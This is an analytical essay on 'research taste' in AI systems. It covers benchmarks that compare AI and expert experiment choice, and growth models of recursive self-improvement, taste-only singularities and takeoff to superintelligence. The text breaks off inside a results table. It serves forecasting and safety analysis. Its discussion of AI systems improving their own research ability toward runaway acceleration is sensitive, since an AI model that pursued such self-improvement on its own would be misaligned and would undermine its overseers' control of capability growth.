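# AI Research Taste: Whether Better Judgment in AI Systems Speeds Up Capabilities Research

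## What research taste is and why it might speed up AI development

Research taste is the judgment needed to pick problems, design experiments and interpret results when no rule gives the right answer. Scientists have long used the phrase about one another, usually to describe what a good supervisor has and a good student still lacks, and people now apply it to AI systems too. AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks on their own) can write and run machine learning experiments. How fast AI improves will depend partly on whether they can also choose good experiments. Some people think taste is the last large obstacle to automating AI research. If they are right, making AI systems wiser for the sake of safety may also make them better at building more powerful AI.

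### A decision about forty GPU hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a comparison of AI systems with human researchers, gives an example of the kind of task it sets. A small team has to train a language model on text in nine languages. It has a pool of about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web pages, including cookie notices and spam, but may train on only 500 million of them. The score is the model's prediction error averaged over the nine languages, each counted equally, although the pool holds nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The team has forty hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) for all its experiments.

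The team has several sensible options for what to run first. It could give each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which would mean repeating the whole Zulu pool more than four times. It could use a second model to filter out low-quality text from the pool, though that would take up some of the forty hours. It could also save the cleanest pages for the end of training, or leave the text alone and tune the learning rate. Some of these options interact. The team can't calculate which will help most, and it doesn't have time to try every combination.

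Everything after the choice is implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code. In Jaffe and Sherburn's worked example, the researcher makes the choice and a separate coding agent implements it without adding ideas of its own. In one paragraph, the researcher asks for the equal split with no filtering, explains what to do when the Zulu runs out and lists the losses to report. This run is a baseline for later runs, and recognizing the need for one already takes a little taste, even though nobody expects it to get the best result.

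The team then has to interpret the results. Suppose a filter lowers the error on German, raises it on Zulu and leaves the average about the same. Filtering may not help, or the filtering model may be so poor at Zulu that it removed good pages. In the second case, the team should keep the filter for German and drop it for Zulu. How the team uses its next ten GPU hours depends on which explanation it believes. Because the task is set in advance, the team does not have to judge whether choosing text for a small multilingual model is worth forty hours in the first place.

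### The parts of taste

Jaffe and Sherburn divide taste into deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results. The first is *problem selection*. Designing experiments and interpreting their results make up *experimental taste*, the judgment still needed once the problem is chosen.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to measure taste in language models, divides taste a little differently. It describes strategic taste as "picking what mountain to climb on" and tactical taste as choosing how to climb it. Experimental design and the analysis of results are tactical, while choosing problems and noticing that an anomaly deserves a closer look are strategic. In practice the two overlap. A researcher who spots an odd bend in a loss curve is interpreting a result, but if she follows it up, she may end the month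 working on a different problem.

Following Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both study the inner workings of neural networks, Mahajan and colleagues define taste overall as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions" when those decisions are open-ended and have no obvious route to the right answer. Nanda's conception is deliberately broad, covering both gut feeling and explicit reasoning, from the choice of question to the write-up. Mahajan and colleagues list as an open question whether someone with good tactical taste will also have good strategic taste. This matters a good deal here because a scored experiment can test tactical taste within days, while it may take years to learn whether a choice of problem was right.

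### Why choice matters when compute is scarce

An agent that solves mathematics problems or writes software can check its work with little time or compute, by comparing an answer with a reference or running a set of tests. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) points out that in machine learning research, an agent can write a candidate solution quickly, but training a model to see whether the candidate works can take hours or days of GPU time, and sometimes vastly more. The agent soon has far more candidates than it can run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) starts from the same imbalance between proposing experiments and executing them. Under those conditions, picking the right candidate to run helps much more than generating another good one.

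AI companies spend heavily on this kind of search. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The shares were about 23% and 12% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest includes making synthetic training data and training unreleased models as well as running experiments. Experimental compute, the computing power used for research experiments, is still a large expense, and choosing experiments better would get more out of it.

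A natural measure of the gain is the *compute multiplier*, which is how many times less experimental compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. A laboratory whose researchers gain a multiplier of two can progress roughly as if it had twice as many chips. Mahajan and colleagues give this as their reason for thinking taste matters to automating AI research, and some growth models of AI progress include a term for it.

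Small differences in judgment can lead to large differences in research results. *A model of research skill*, an essay that draws on interviews with machine learning researchers, gives the example of a theorem that takes four steps to prove. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time succeeds in 41% of attempts (0.8⁴), while someone who picks it 60% of the time succeeds in 13%. The first person succeeds about three times as often, and would succeed nearly 18 times as often if the proof took ten steps. The essay also applies this point to hypotheses, where a researcher with five more bits of evidence than a rival has 1/32 as many possibilities to consider.

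In this arithmetic, a wrong move ruins the whole attempt, but researchers notice mistakes and back up, which narrows the gap between good and poor taste. When attempts cost almost nothing, a researcher with poor taste can also make more of them. So the advantage of good taste is greatest when each attempt is expensive and any failure shows up late, as in a large training run.

### Taste as a stock that wears out

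Researchers develop taste mostly by watching ideas succeed and fail. *A model of research skill* compares the sources of this feedback. A researcher's own experiments are the most reliable source, but a big one may take a month to set up and run. Reading papers is quicker, but they over-represent ideas that worked. A mentor can react to ten ideas in an hour, about 7,000 times faster than running the experiments by the essay's estimate, but is sometimes wrong. Feedback on an experiment's design arrives much sooner than feedback on the choice of problem, so we would expect people, and probably AI systems, to develop taste in experiment design first.

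Oliver Sourbut (2025) argues in *You Can't Skip Exploration* that how much researchers learn depends on how many experiments they run, how informative those experiments are, and how much general insight they extract from each. Taste and deliberate planning determine how informative the experiments are. Sourbut describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, and distinguishes the ability to come up with promising proposals from the ability to tell good proposals from bad, much as a chef differs from a food critic. His main claim is that even the fastest and best-informed reasoner imaginable would still have to experiment to find out what it did not know, although it could choose its experiments better.

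On this view taste is a kind of capital. Researchers build it up through experience, and it depreciates: individuals lose their edge, and the frontier of the field moves until old intuitions no longer fit. In a field as quick as AI, Sourbut notes, the loss can be very rapid. The idea goes easily into symbols, though he uses none. Let *T* be the stock of taste, *E* the rate at which a researcher gains relevant experience, *s* the taste gained from each unit of it, and *δ* the rate of depreciation. Then

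d*T*/d*t* = *sE* − *δT*

and the stock settles at *sE*/*δ*. Faster experiments raise *E*, but if they also push the frontier along faster they raise *δ*, and should both double the stock stays where it was. Feeding an AI system every textbook and interview transcript in the field lifts *T* once, after which the gain decays. For a lasting improvement, experience has to outrun the field, or the system has to learn more from each piece of it. Sourbut thinks AI systems may have an advantage here, because copies of a model can share what each has observed and their total exposure could exceed the longest human career.

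It is less clear how well taste transfers between fields. Sourbut thinks that general principles of exploration, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, transfer, but that researchers develop a sense of which experiments are worth running in a field only by spending time in it. Experts who change fields contribute to the new one, but almost always after getting to know it in some depth.

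### What wisdom shares with taste

Wisdom here means good judgment about ends, large risks and the limits of one's own knowledge when problems are ambiguous or new. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar psychological account. It defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are problems that analytic techniques such as optimization can't solve. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the situation keeps changing or lies far outside experience.

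People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how things will unfold, and formal calculation, which often give conflicting advice. Wisdom therefore also requires metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Johnson and colleagues argue that people use metacognition to seek out the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the outcome is plausible. One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history than she does. Her expertise in cardiology would not have been enough to prompt this, because she also had to recognize what she did not know.

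Much of this also applies to research. A researcher's confidence needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often she is right, or she will mistake a lucky run for a discovery. She also needs to know when to stop and when she has framed a problem badly. The nine-language team would have had a badly framed problem if it had spent thirty hours refining its filter before realizing that the real problem was too little Zulu data. Frontier research is also intractable in several of the senses above, because the field keeps changing and the interesting results lie outside past experience.

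According to Johnson and colleagues, most models of wisdom treat concern for others and for the common good as central, but research taste has no counterpart to that concern. A researcher with excellent taste may pick the experiment that strengthens a model fastest and never ask whether anyone should build the model. Problem selection comes closest to a judgment about ends because it involves deciding which problems matter, but that decision depends on a goal that taste doesn't supply. Mahajan and colleagues, for instance, use projects that accelerate AI progress as their example of good ones.

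Johnson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of metacognition. One kind, which includes monitoring one's memory and checking one's reasoning, improves performance on well-structured tasks with clear criteria of accuracy. The other, *perspectival* metacognition, is central to their account of wisdom and concerns value-laden problems where people need to coordinate several partly incompatible standpoints. The more an experiment resembles a well-structured task with a score at the end, the less reason there is to expect perspectival metacognition to help anyone choose it. Intellectual humility doesn't fit this division well, because they list it as a perspectival skill but every experimentalist needs it.

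### The argument that wisdom speeds up capabilities

Capabilities research here means research that improves what AI systems can do, whatever people use them for.

1. Once AI systems can implement experiments well, research taste is the main remaining bottleneck in automating capabilities research.
2. Wisdom and research taste rest on shared abilities.
3. Therefore, work that makes AI systems wiser also speeds up capabilities research.

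Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) supports premise 1. The company writes that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to choose, and that these gaps separate today's AI from a system that could design its own successor. The premise could fail in at least two ways. Faster coding might produce a worrying acceleration without any improvement in taste, a possibility that Mahajan and colleagues leave open. Or compute might be so scarce that even excellent choices add little speed. Researchers can use growth models to work out what follows from each assumption. Tests that give AI systems and human experts the same compute can show whether a gap in taste exists, and company records and interviews can show what slows researchers down. The answer may also change from year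 to year as AI systems overcome existing bottlenecks.

Premise 2 is harder to test. Finding that wiser models also choose better experiments would be weak evidence, since a more capable model tends to be better at most things. A better test would be to train a system to be wiser, hold the rest of its training constant, and measure whether its choice of experiments improves. The premise is plausible if research taste depends mostly on general principles, but less so if it depends mostly on familiarity with the field, because training a model to think carefully about distant risks would teach it little about learning rates.

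Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion requires two more assumptions. The abilities that wisdom training improves must be the ones holding back capabilities research, and AI companies must not already be supplying them by other means. A company that trains its models directly for research judgment would gain little from somebody else's work on wisdom. The *spillover*, meaning the gain in capabilities research from work meant to improve judgment for safety, could be anywhere from negligible to larger than the intended benefit. The argument does not establish how large it is.

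How much spillover is acceptable depends on what else the work achieves. *Differential development* means speeding up protective technologies or abilities relative to dangerous ones, which allows for some spillover. A project that brought forward sound judgment about large risks by a year and capabilities research by a week would meet this standard. Some of the spillover may also help research on making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, because that research needs well-chosen experiments too. Sourbut suggests giving AI systems research logs and expert interviews from beneficial fields in particular, so that they acquire taste in those fields before riskier ones. That would work only to the extent that taste doesn't transfer between fields, and the less it transfers, the weaker premise 2 becomes.

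## Growth models that treat research taste as an input

How much AI development would speed up with better taste depends on how fast AI systems gain taste as they become more capable and how fast further improvements to AI become harder to find. Several groups have put these rates, or similar ones, into growth models like those economists use to study how research raises productivity. An informal argument that taste alone could drive runaway growth is a good introduction to the equations.

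### Room above the human range

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a comment replying to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, bases its argument on differences between people. The very best researchers seem to learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as researchers at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience. The distribution also has a heavy upper tail, with no sign that people are near a limit. So in a population trillions of times larger, some people with ordinary-looking brains would exceed today's best scientists by another factor of ten or more. AI systems can differ from human brains far more than people differ from one another, so they should have room to exceed today's best scientists by even more.

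Suppose an AI system with the taste of a top human expert does research that doubles its own taste, and then doubles it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, and each later doubling is faster still, taste grows faster than exponentially until something changes. The comment's name for this is the "Tastularity". Taste could matter a good deal even without it, because gains in taste would combine with gains in speed, coordination and the number of copies running, and together they might cross a threshold that gains in taste alone would not reach.

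Greenblatt replied using his own framework, in which better algorithms let AI systems supply more research labor. He agreed that taste could raise the return, and guessed that labor might grow as algorithmic improvement to the power 1.3 rather than 1.0, so a tenfold improvement would yield about twenty times the research labor instead of ten. He guessed a higher power partly because returns diminish less steeply when there are several different ways to improve, but he had no strong view on the size of the effect.

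Comparing human brains gives decent evidence that research taste can exceed the human level, but very little evidence about how quickly an AI system would improve beyond it. The factor of ten may also be too large, since famous researchers tend to have more compute, better colleagues and some luck. The comment's boldest claim, that enough taste would make new experiments unnecessary, conflicts with Sourbut's point that no reasoner can work out what the existing evidence leaves open.

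### From experiments to research effort

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland et al., 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to estimate how fast AI will progress. It divides AI research into coding, which covers everything involved in implementing experiments, and taste. Its milestones include an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in taste. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes later.

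A reader who talked the model through with its creators posted a summary of the equations beneath the announcement. The first equation combines coding labor *N* and experimental compute *Q* into experiment throughput *X*, roughly the rate at which a company gets experiments done:

*X* = [*a*(*Q*^0.65)^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)(*N*^0.5)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. Doubling the compute yields less than twice as many useful experiments, and doubling the number of coders working in parallel yields less than twice as much work. The weight *a* sets the relative importance of compute. The parameter *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other, and its median value is −0.155.

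Because *ρ* is negative, the labor term shrinks to zero as *N* grows without limit, and *X* approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland puts the speed-up from unlimited coding at around 15 times. At that limit, a company could code anything instantly, but it would have no more chips than before and would choose experiments no better. The summary gives the modelers' 90% interval for this limit as 2 to 201. Coding agents would add little at the low end of that range, but at the high end they could transform the field without any improvement in taste.

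Research effort *R* is taste multiplied by throughput:

*R* = *T* × *X*

In the model, taste multiplies the whole bracketed term, so doubling it doubles research effort however scarce compute is. Taste can therefore partly substitute for compute. Once coding is abundant, doubling taste has the same effect as using about 2.9 times as many chips, because throughput grows as compute to the power 0.65 and 2^(1/0.65) ≈ 2.9.

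The modelers assume that taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution, with the median researcher at 1 and the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI system gains a fixed number of standard deviations for each doubling of *effective compute*, which is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability). Its taste is therefore proportional to *E*^*m*, where *E* is effective compute and *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of *E*. AI systems replace the people whose taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the average over the researchers who remain. That average rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers and faster once everyone relies on AI judgment.

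The same reader doubted that the model should average people's taste, because the few best people set directions for everyone else and so have disproportionate influence. One of the modelers replied that the team had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time. If the objection is correct, then compared with what the model assumes, companies already benefit more from their best people's taste, and AI systems need better taste before they add anything.

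The last equation turns research effort into algorithmic efficiency, *S*:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−*β*) × *R*

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Raising *S* tenfold takes 10^*β* times as much accumulated research, or about 2.5 times as much at *β* = 0.4.

### When taste alone sustains acceleration

Now hold coding labor, experimental compute and training compute fixed. Effective compute can then grow only through *S*, which makes taste proportional to *S*^*m*. Throughput is a constant, so research effort is also proportional to *S*^*m*, and for some constant *c*

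d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *S*^(1−*β*+*m*)

Dividing by *S* gives the growth rate:

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *c* × *S*^(*m*−*β*)

When *m* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises with efficiency, so progress accelerates even without new chips or extra coding. The modelers call this a taste-only singularity. When *m* is smaller than *β*, each algorithmic improvement adds too little taste to offset the greater difficulty of the remaining problems, and growth slows. Integrating the equation shows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β*−*m*) times as long as the one before.

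| *m* | *β* | Length of each efficiency doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 13.9 years |
| 0.248 | 0.315 | 1.05 | 12.4 years |

The first three rows use illustrative values, and the last uses the model's median values. In the first row, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years, which is why people call this a singularity. Real algorithms would reach physical limits well before that. Over the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the rows differ by a large but not overwhelming amount.

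The announcement uses a slightly different measure, the time research speed takes to double. Research speed here rises with taste, and taste doubles once for every 1/*m* doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the last. At the median values, each takes 20% longer, and there is no taste-only singularity. But the uncertainty is wide. With Lifland's parameters, doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

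A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because the chip supply keeps growing and coding keeps improving. According to the reader's summary, the median simulation takes five years to get from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland expects a faster takeoff than his model predicts. He raised the probability that this transition takes less than three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

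A one-time 10% improvement in taste from wisdom training would raise *c* by 10% and shorten each later doubling by about 9%. But it would not change *m* − *β*, so progress that was already slowing would keep slowing. To change that, the training method would have to make taste rise more steeply with effective compute.

The result also depends strongly on the assumed spread in human taste. In the model's distribution, taste at the 99.9th percentile is about 2.2 times taste at the 90th, whereas the Tastularity comment puts the very best at about ten times the 90th percentile. If "the very best" means the 99.9th percentile, the comment implies that each standard deviation raises taste by three times as much on a logarithmic scale. If AI still climbed through the human range at the same pace, *m* would triple to about 0.75, well above *β*.

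The evidence is even weaker beyond the human range. The reader noted that, on this curve, a system nine standard deviations above the median would have about fifty times the median researcher's taste, and had no idea whether research ideas could be fifty times better. The modelers replied that the full model bends the curve downward by including a limit on taste, and that the curve fits reasonably well within the human range, according to a survey of 12 people.

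Updates to these forecasts have mostly concerned the date of automated coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and reported that Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The reasons he lists concern coding agents, above all their *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again and reported better modeling and evidence.

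*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats coding and research taste as one skill. It also criticizes the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on how time horizons grow, since changing one parameter for that growth can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Combining coding and taste makes sense if they are two ends of a range from small tasks to large ones. But a model that combines them can't be used to predict the effect of improving taste alone.

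### Feedback through capabilities as a whole

Economists have modeled the same loop without a separate term for taste. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in human labor or physical compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their analysis uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

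Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency (the *S* of the previous model), *Ȧ* the rate at which it improves, and *C* the capability of AI systems. Algorithms that are already good affect the search for better ones, usually by leaving fewer easy gains. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Progress accelerates when the two effects together exceed one:

*ε*(*Ȧ*,*A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*,*C*) × *ε*(*C*,*A*) > 1

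In the AI Futures Model, with taste as the only channel, the first term is 1 − *β* and the product is *m*. The economists' condition then becomes 1 − *β* + *m* > 1, or *m* > *β*. The condition for a taste-only singularity is therefore a special case of theirs.

To put numbers on the condition, they rewrite it as three quantities whose product must exceed one. The first, the return to research, compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research inputs. It is about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. This means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. The third, the extra research effort from each additional point, must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For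 example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent. At that point, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic staff surveyed in the meantime reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required at least a ninefold gain.

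The 9% may be too high, since the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and human labor is only part of what goes into research. It could also be too low, because it is an average over more than a year and the latest ECI points may be worth more than the early ones. The threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but published estimates for language models range from 1.5 to 10 times. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, and the condition would already hold. At 2.5 times a year, the threshold rises to 18%. The finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on an uncertain growth rate.

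It also captures little about taste, because the productivity survey mostly measured help with the work people already do, much of it coding. If AI systems later learn to choose experiments better than people can, the value of an ECI point could jump with no warning in the earlier data. Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" as one way human labor might remain a bottleneck, and list modeling it among their next steps.

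They do separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce value in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capabilities, so AI could rapidly get better at optimizing code and other easily checked tasks while staying mediocre at messier work. They suggest that taste might lag in the same way, with research agents beating benchmarks but failing to find the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. Experimental taste for scored problems would then improve well before the ability to choose problems.

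Progress can stall when AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth makes the whole 1.8 times more efficient, and eliminating it only doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call advances that stall this way growth spurts. They expect the biggest early gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models cheaper to run. They expect smaller gains in designing new architectures, where each check takes more resources and judgment matters more.

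### Automating tasks one by one

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that add up all research labor on one scale. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, each of which AI either can or cannot do. *Capability* is the share of tasks AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on them per unit of inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models.

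Sustained acceleration then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability does, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks with no increase in total AI labor. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed one. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli derives a return of 3.45 for capability from the growth of time horizons.

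Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the input ranges reflect the spread of published estimates. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Tadepalli states that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste. Its result, that the likely bottleneck is the cost of running AI researchers rather than what they can do, is therefore weaker evidence against the importance of taste than it first appears. The model treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, as if it did the same job at lower cost. This makes quality and quantity interchangeable within each task,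 which is tolerable for writing tests but much less so for choosing a research program, where many mediocre choices can replace a good one only if somebody has the resources to try them all.

The time-horizon method is also a problem here, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it. Choosing the right experiment may take an expert an afternoon, so once AI can handle day-long tasks, the model counts that choice as automated, even if the AI chooses badly.

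The model is still useful for the case where AI never acquires taste. Suppose that researchers spend a fifth of their time choosing problems and experiments, and AI can do everything else without limit. Researchers would then spend all their time choosing. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, research output rises at most fivefold. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about substitution, the ceiling is about 62 times the original output. Lack of taste could therefore limit progress severely, or hardly at all for years, depending on how easily research tasks substitute for one another, which nobody has measured directly in AI research.

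### Compute, data and labor as rival bottlenecks

Lifland expects any very fast intelligence explosion to come mainly from taste, and in the AI Futures Model this follows from putting taste outside the throughput equation. If taste instead multiplied coding labor inside that equation, even perfect taste would run into the same compute limit as perfect coding. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 80% of experimental compute goes to runs that a perfect judge would have skipped. Skipping them would allow five times as many useful experiments on the same compute, and after that only more chips would help. People who expect more from taste can answer that a better researcher also thinks of experiments no one else had considered, so the gain has no such fixed limit.

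Experiments with real budgets could settle how far judgment can replace compute, but the existing evidence comes from company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well research labor substitutes for experimental compute, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive. Tadepalli says the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Against the view that compute will limit progress, Lifland also argues that companies with huge amounts of AI labor could move to lines of research that need fewer experiments.

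By a rough calculation, taste and compute contribute about equally while the supply of chips is still growing, so taste does not stand out as the single main driver. Cunningham and colleagues put growth in training compute at four to five times a year, and they use a threefold yearly rate for both algorithmic efficiency and experimental compute. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency together then raise effective compute about 13-fold a year. At the AI Futures Model's median *m*, that growth would improve an AI system's taste by a factor of about 1.9 a year. With abundant coding, the threefold rise in experimental compute would improve throughput by a factor of about 2.0.

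Growth in taste also depends on growth in training compute. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms still improved threefold a year, the same formula would give only a 1.3-fold annual gain in taste. Fixed compute therefore slows growth in taste, which is the input most able to keep acceleration going when compute is fixed.

Training compute may also limit how much a better algorithm helps. By Tadepalli's account, Gundlach and colleagues explained a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more in larger training runs. If future discoveries are like that, a system with excellent taste could pick the right algorithm and see little benefit until somebody built a bigger data center. It would also learn less from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility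 that researchers found such methods because growing compute gave them good reason to look for them. With compute fixed, good taste might lead them to look for other methods.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, from better filtering of web text to costly examples for later training. Choosing what to filter takes taste, as in the nine-language task, but paying experts to write examples does not, so only part of the data bottleneck is a taste bottleneck. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and Lifland lengthened his timelines partly because data might not keep up.

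The need for human labor and the need for better taste can overlap as limits on research. If companies still need people because AI systems choose poorly, as Anthropic's account of the remaining gaps suggests, then labor is scarce because those systems lack taste. If companies need people for other reasons, such as debugging large systems or getting access to data, better judgment in AI systems would not relieve the shortage.

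### Which inputs are measured and which are guessed

According to the announcement of the AI Futures Model, only some of the model's parameters rest on data and "the rest are intuitive guesses". The inputs most relevant to research taste are among the least certain.

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | Measured from past models; estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times |
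| Response of capability to training compute | 6.5 ECI points per *e*-fold increase (about 2.7 times) | Measured by regression across models |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, *β* | 0.315 | Fitted to the history of AI progress since the 2010s |
| Spread of human taste | 3.7 times, median to 99.9th percentile | Mostly survey opinion |
| Pace at which AI taste moves through the human range | Part of *m* = 0.248 | Extrapolated from other skills |
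| Ceiling on gains from coding | About 15 times | Judgment; interval of 2 to 201 |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | About 9% | Inferred from a staff survey |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Assumed to be small | No public data |

The fitted value of *β* is uncertain because it depends on how the model combines past labor, compute and taste. If researchers' taste improved during the 2010s and the model doesn't include that improvement, some of the progress attributed to easy ideas came from better judgment.

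Companies could fill in several of these rows by surveying their research managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. A more expensive version would give teams random amounts of each. Neither method would show how fast AI taste is growing, which, according to the reader's summary, is a leading influence on the time from automated coding to superintelligence. On AXRP, Lifland called it the most important parameter for a fast explosion and said that, publicly at least, it "essentially hasn't been studied at all". Researchers have since begun to measure it through controlled comparisons of AI systems with human experts.

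## Tests of choosing experiments when results can be scored

TasteVal, the source of the nine-language example, is the most direct of these comparisons. Jaffe and Sherburn built its eight tasks from scratch, spending about thirty hours on each. The tasks include selecting pre-training data, fine-tuning models, modeling human preferences and defending models against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn solutions from the internet, and the nine-language task is public only because the benchmark doesn't use it. Every task has a continuous score, and the best achievable score is far better than what an expert reaches in the time allowed, which leaves room to measure models much better than people.

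### Separating the choice from the coding

As in the nine-language example, one agent, the Researcher, chooses the experiments and another, the Coder, implements them. The Researcher is the model under test. It reads the task description, the training and validation data, and the reports of its earlier experiments, and it can search the web. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it reports measurements without drawing conclusions. If the description of an experiment omits something important, the Coder sends the description back instead of guessing. Two other models check the messages between them. One rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder or tell it how to write the code, and the other catches reports that contain research advice or scores from the hidden test set.

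Each run has a single H100, a data-center GPU from Nvidia, and ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking does not count toward the GPU time. The Researcher sees a validation score for every submission, but the result that counts comes from test data it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, then directed the same Coder as the models under the same budgets, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The Coder was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, while a model's result is its average over six runs. This makes the baseline hard for models to match, since a typical expert would also fall short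 of it. But each task had three experts on average, so the best of them may be well below the best in the field.

Splitting the roles might also have held the models back, because a Researcher never sees the code or the raw logs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it did about equally well either way.

### Working out the compute multiplier

Suppose the best expert finishes a task at a certain score after 40 GPU hours, and a model passes that score at hour 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The comparison always uses the final score of the worse run, and that run counts as having used its whole budget. So if the model does worse, and the expert reached the model's final score at hour 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over runs and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another cancel out. Because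 models far from the expert level are hard to compare with experts directly, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 or Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units.

A second measure doesn't account for how quickly the Researcher reached its final score. It scales that score so that a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the best expert's submission gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
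|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |
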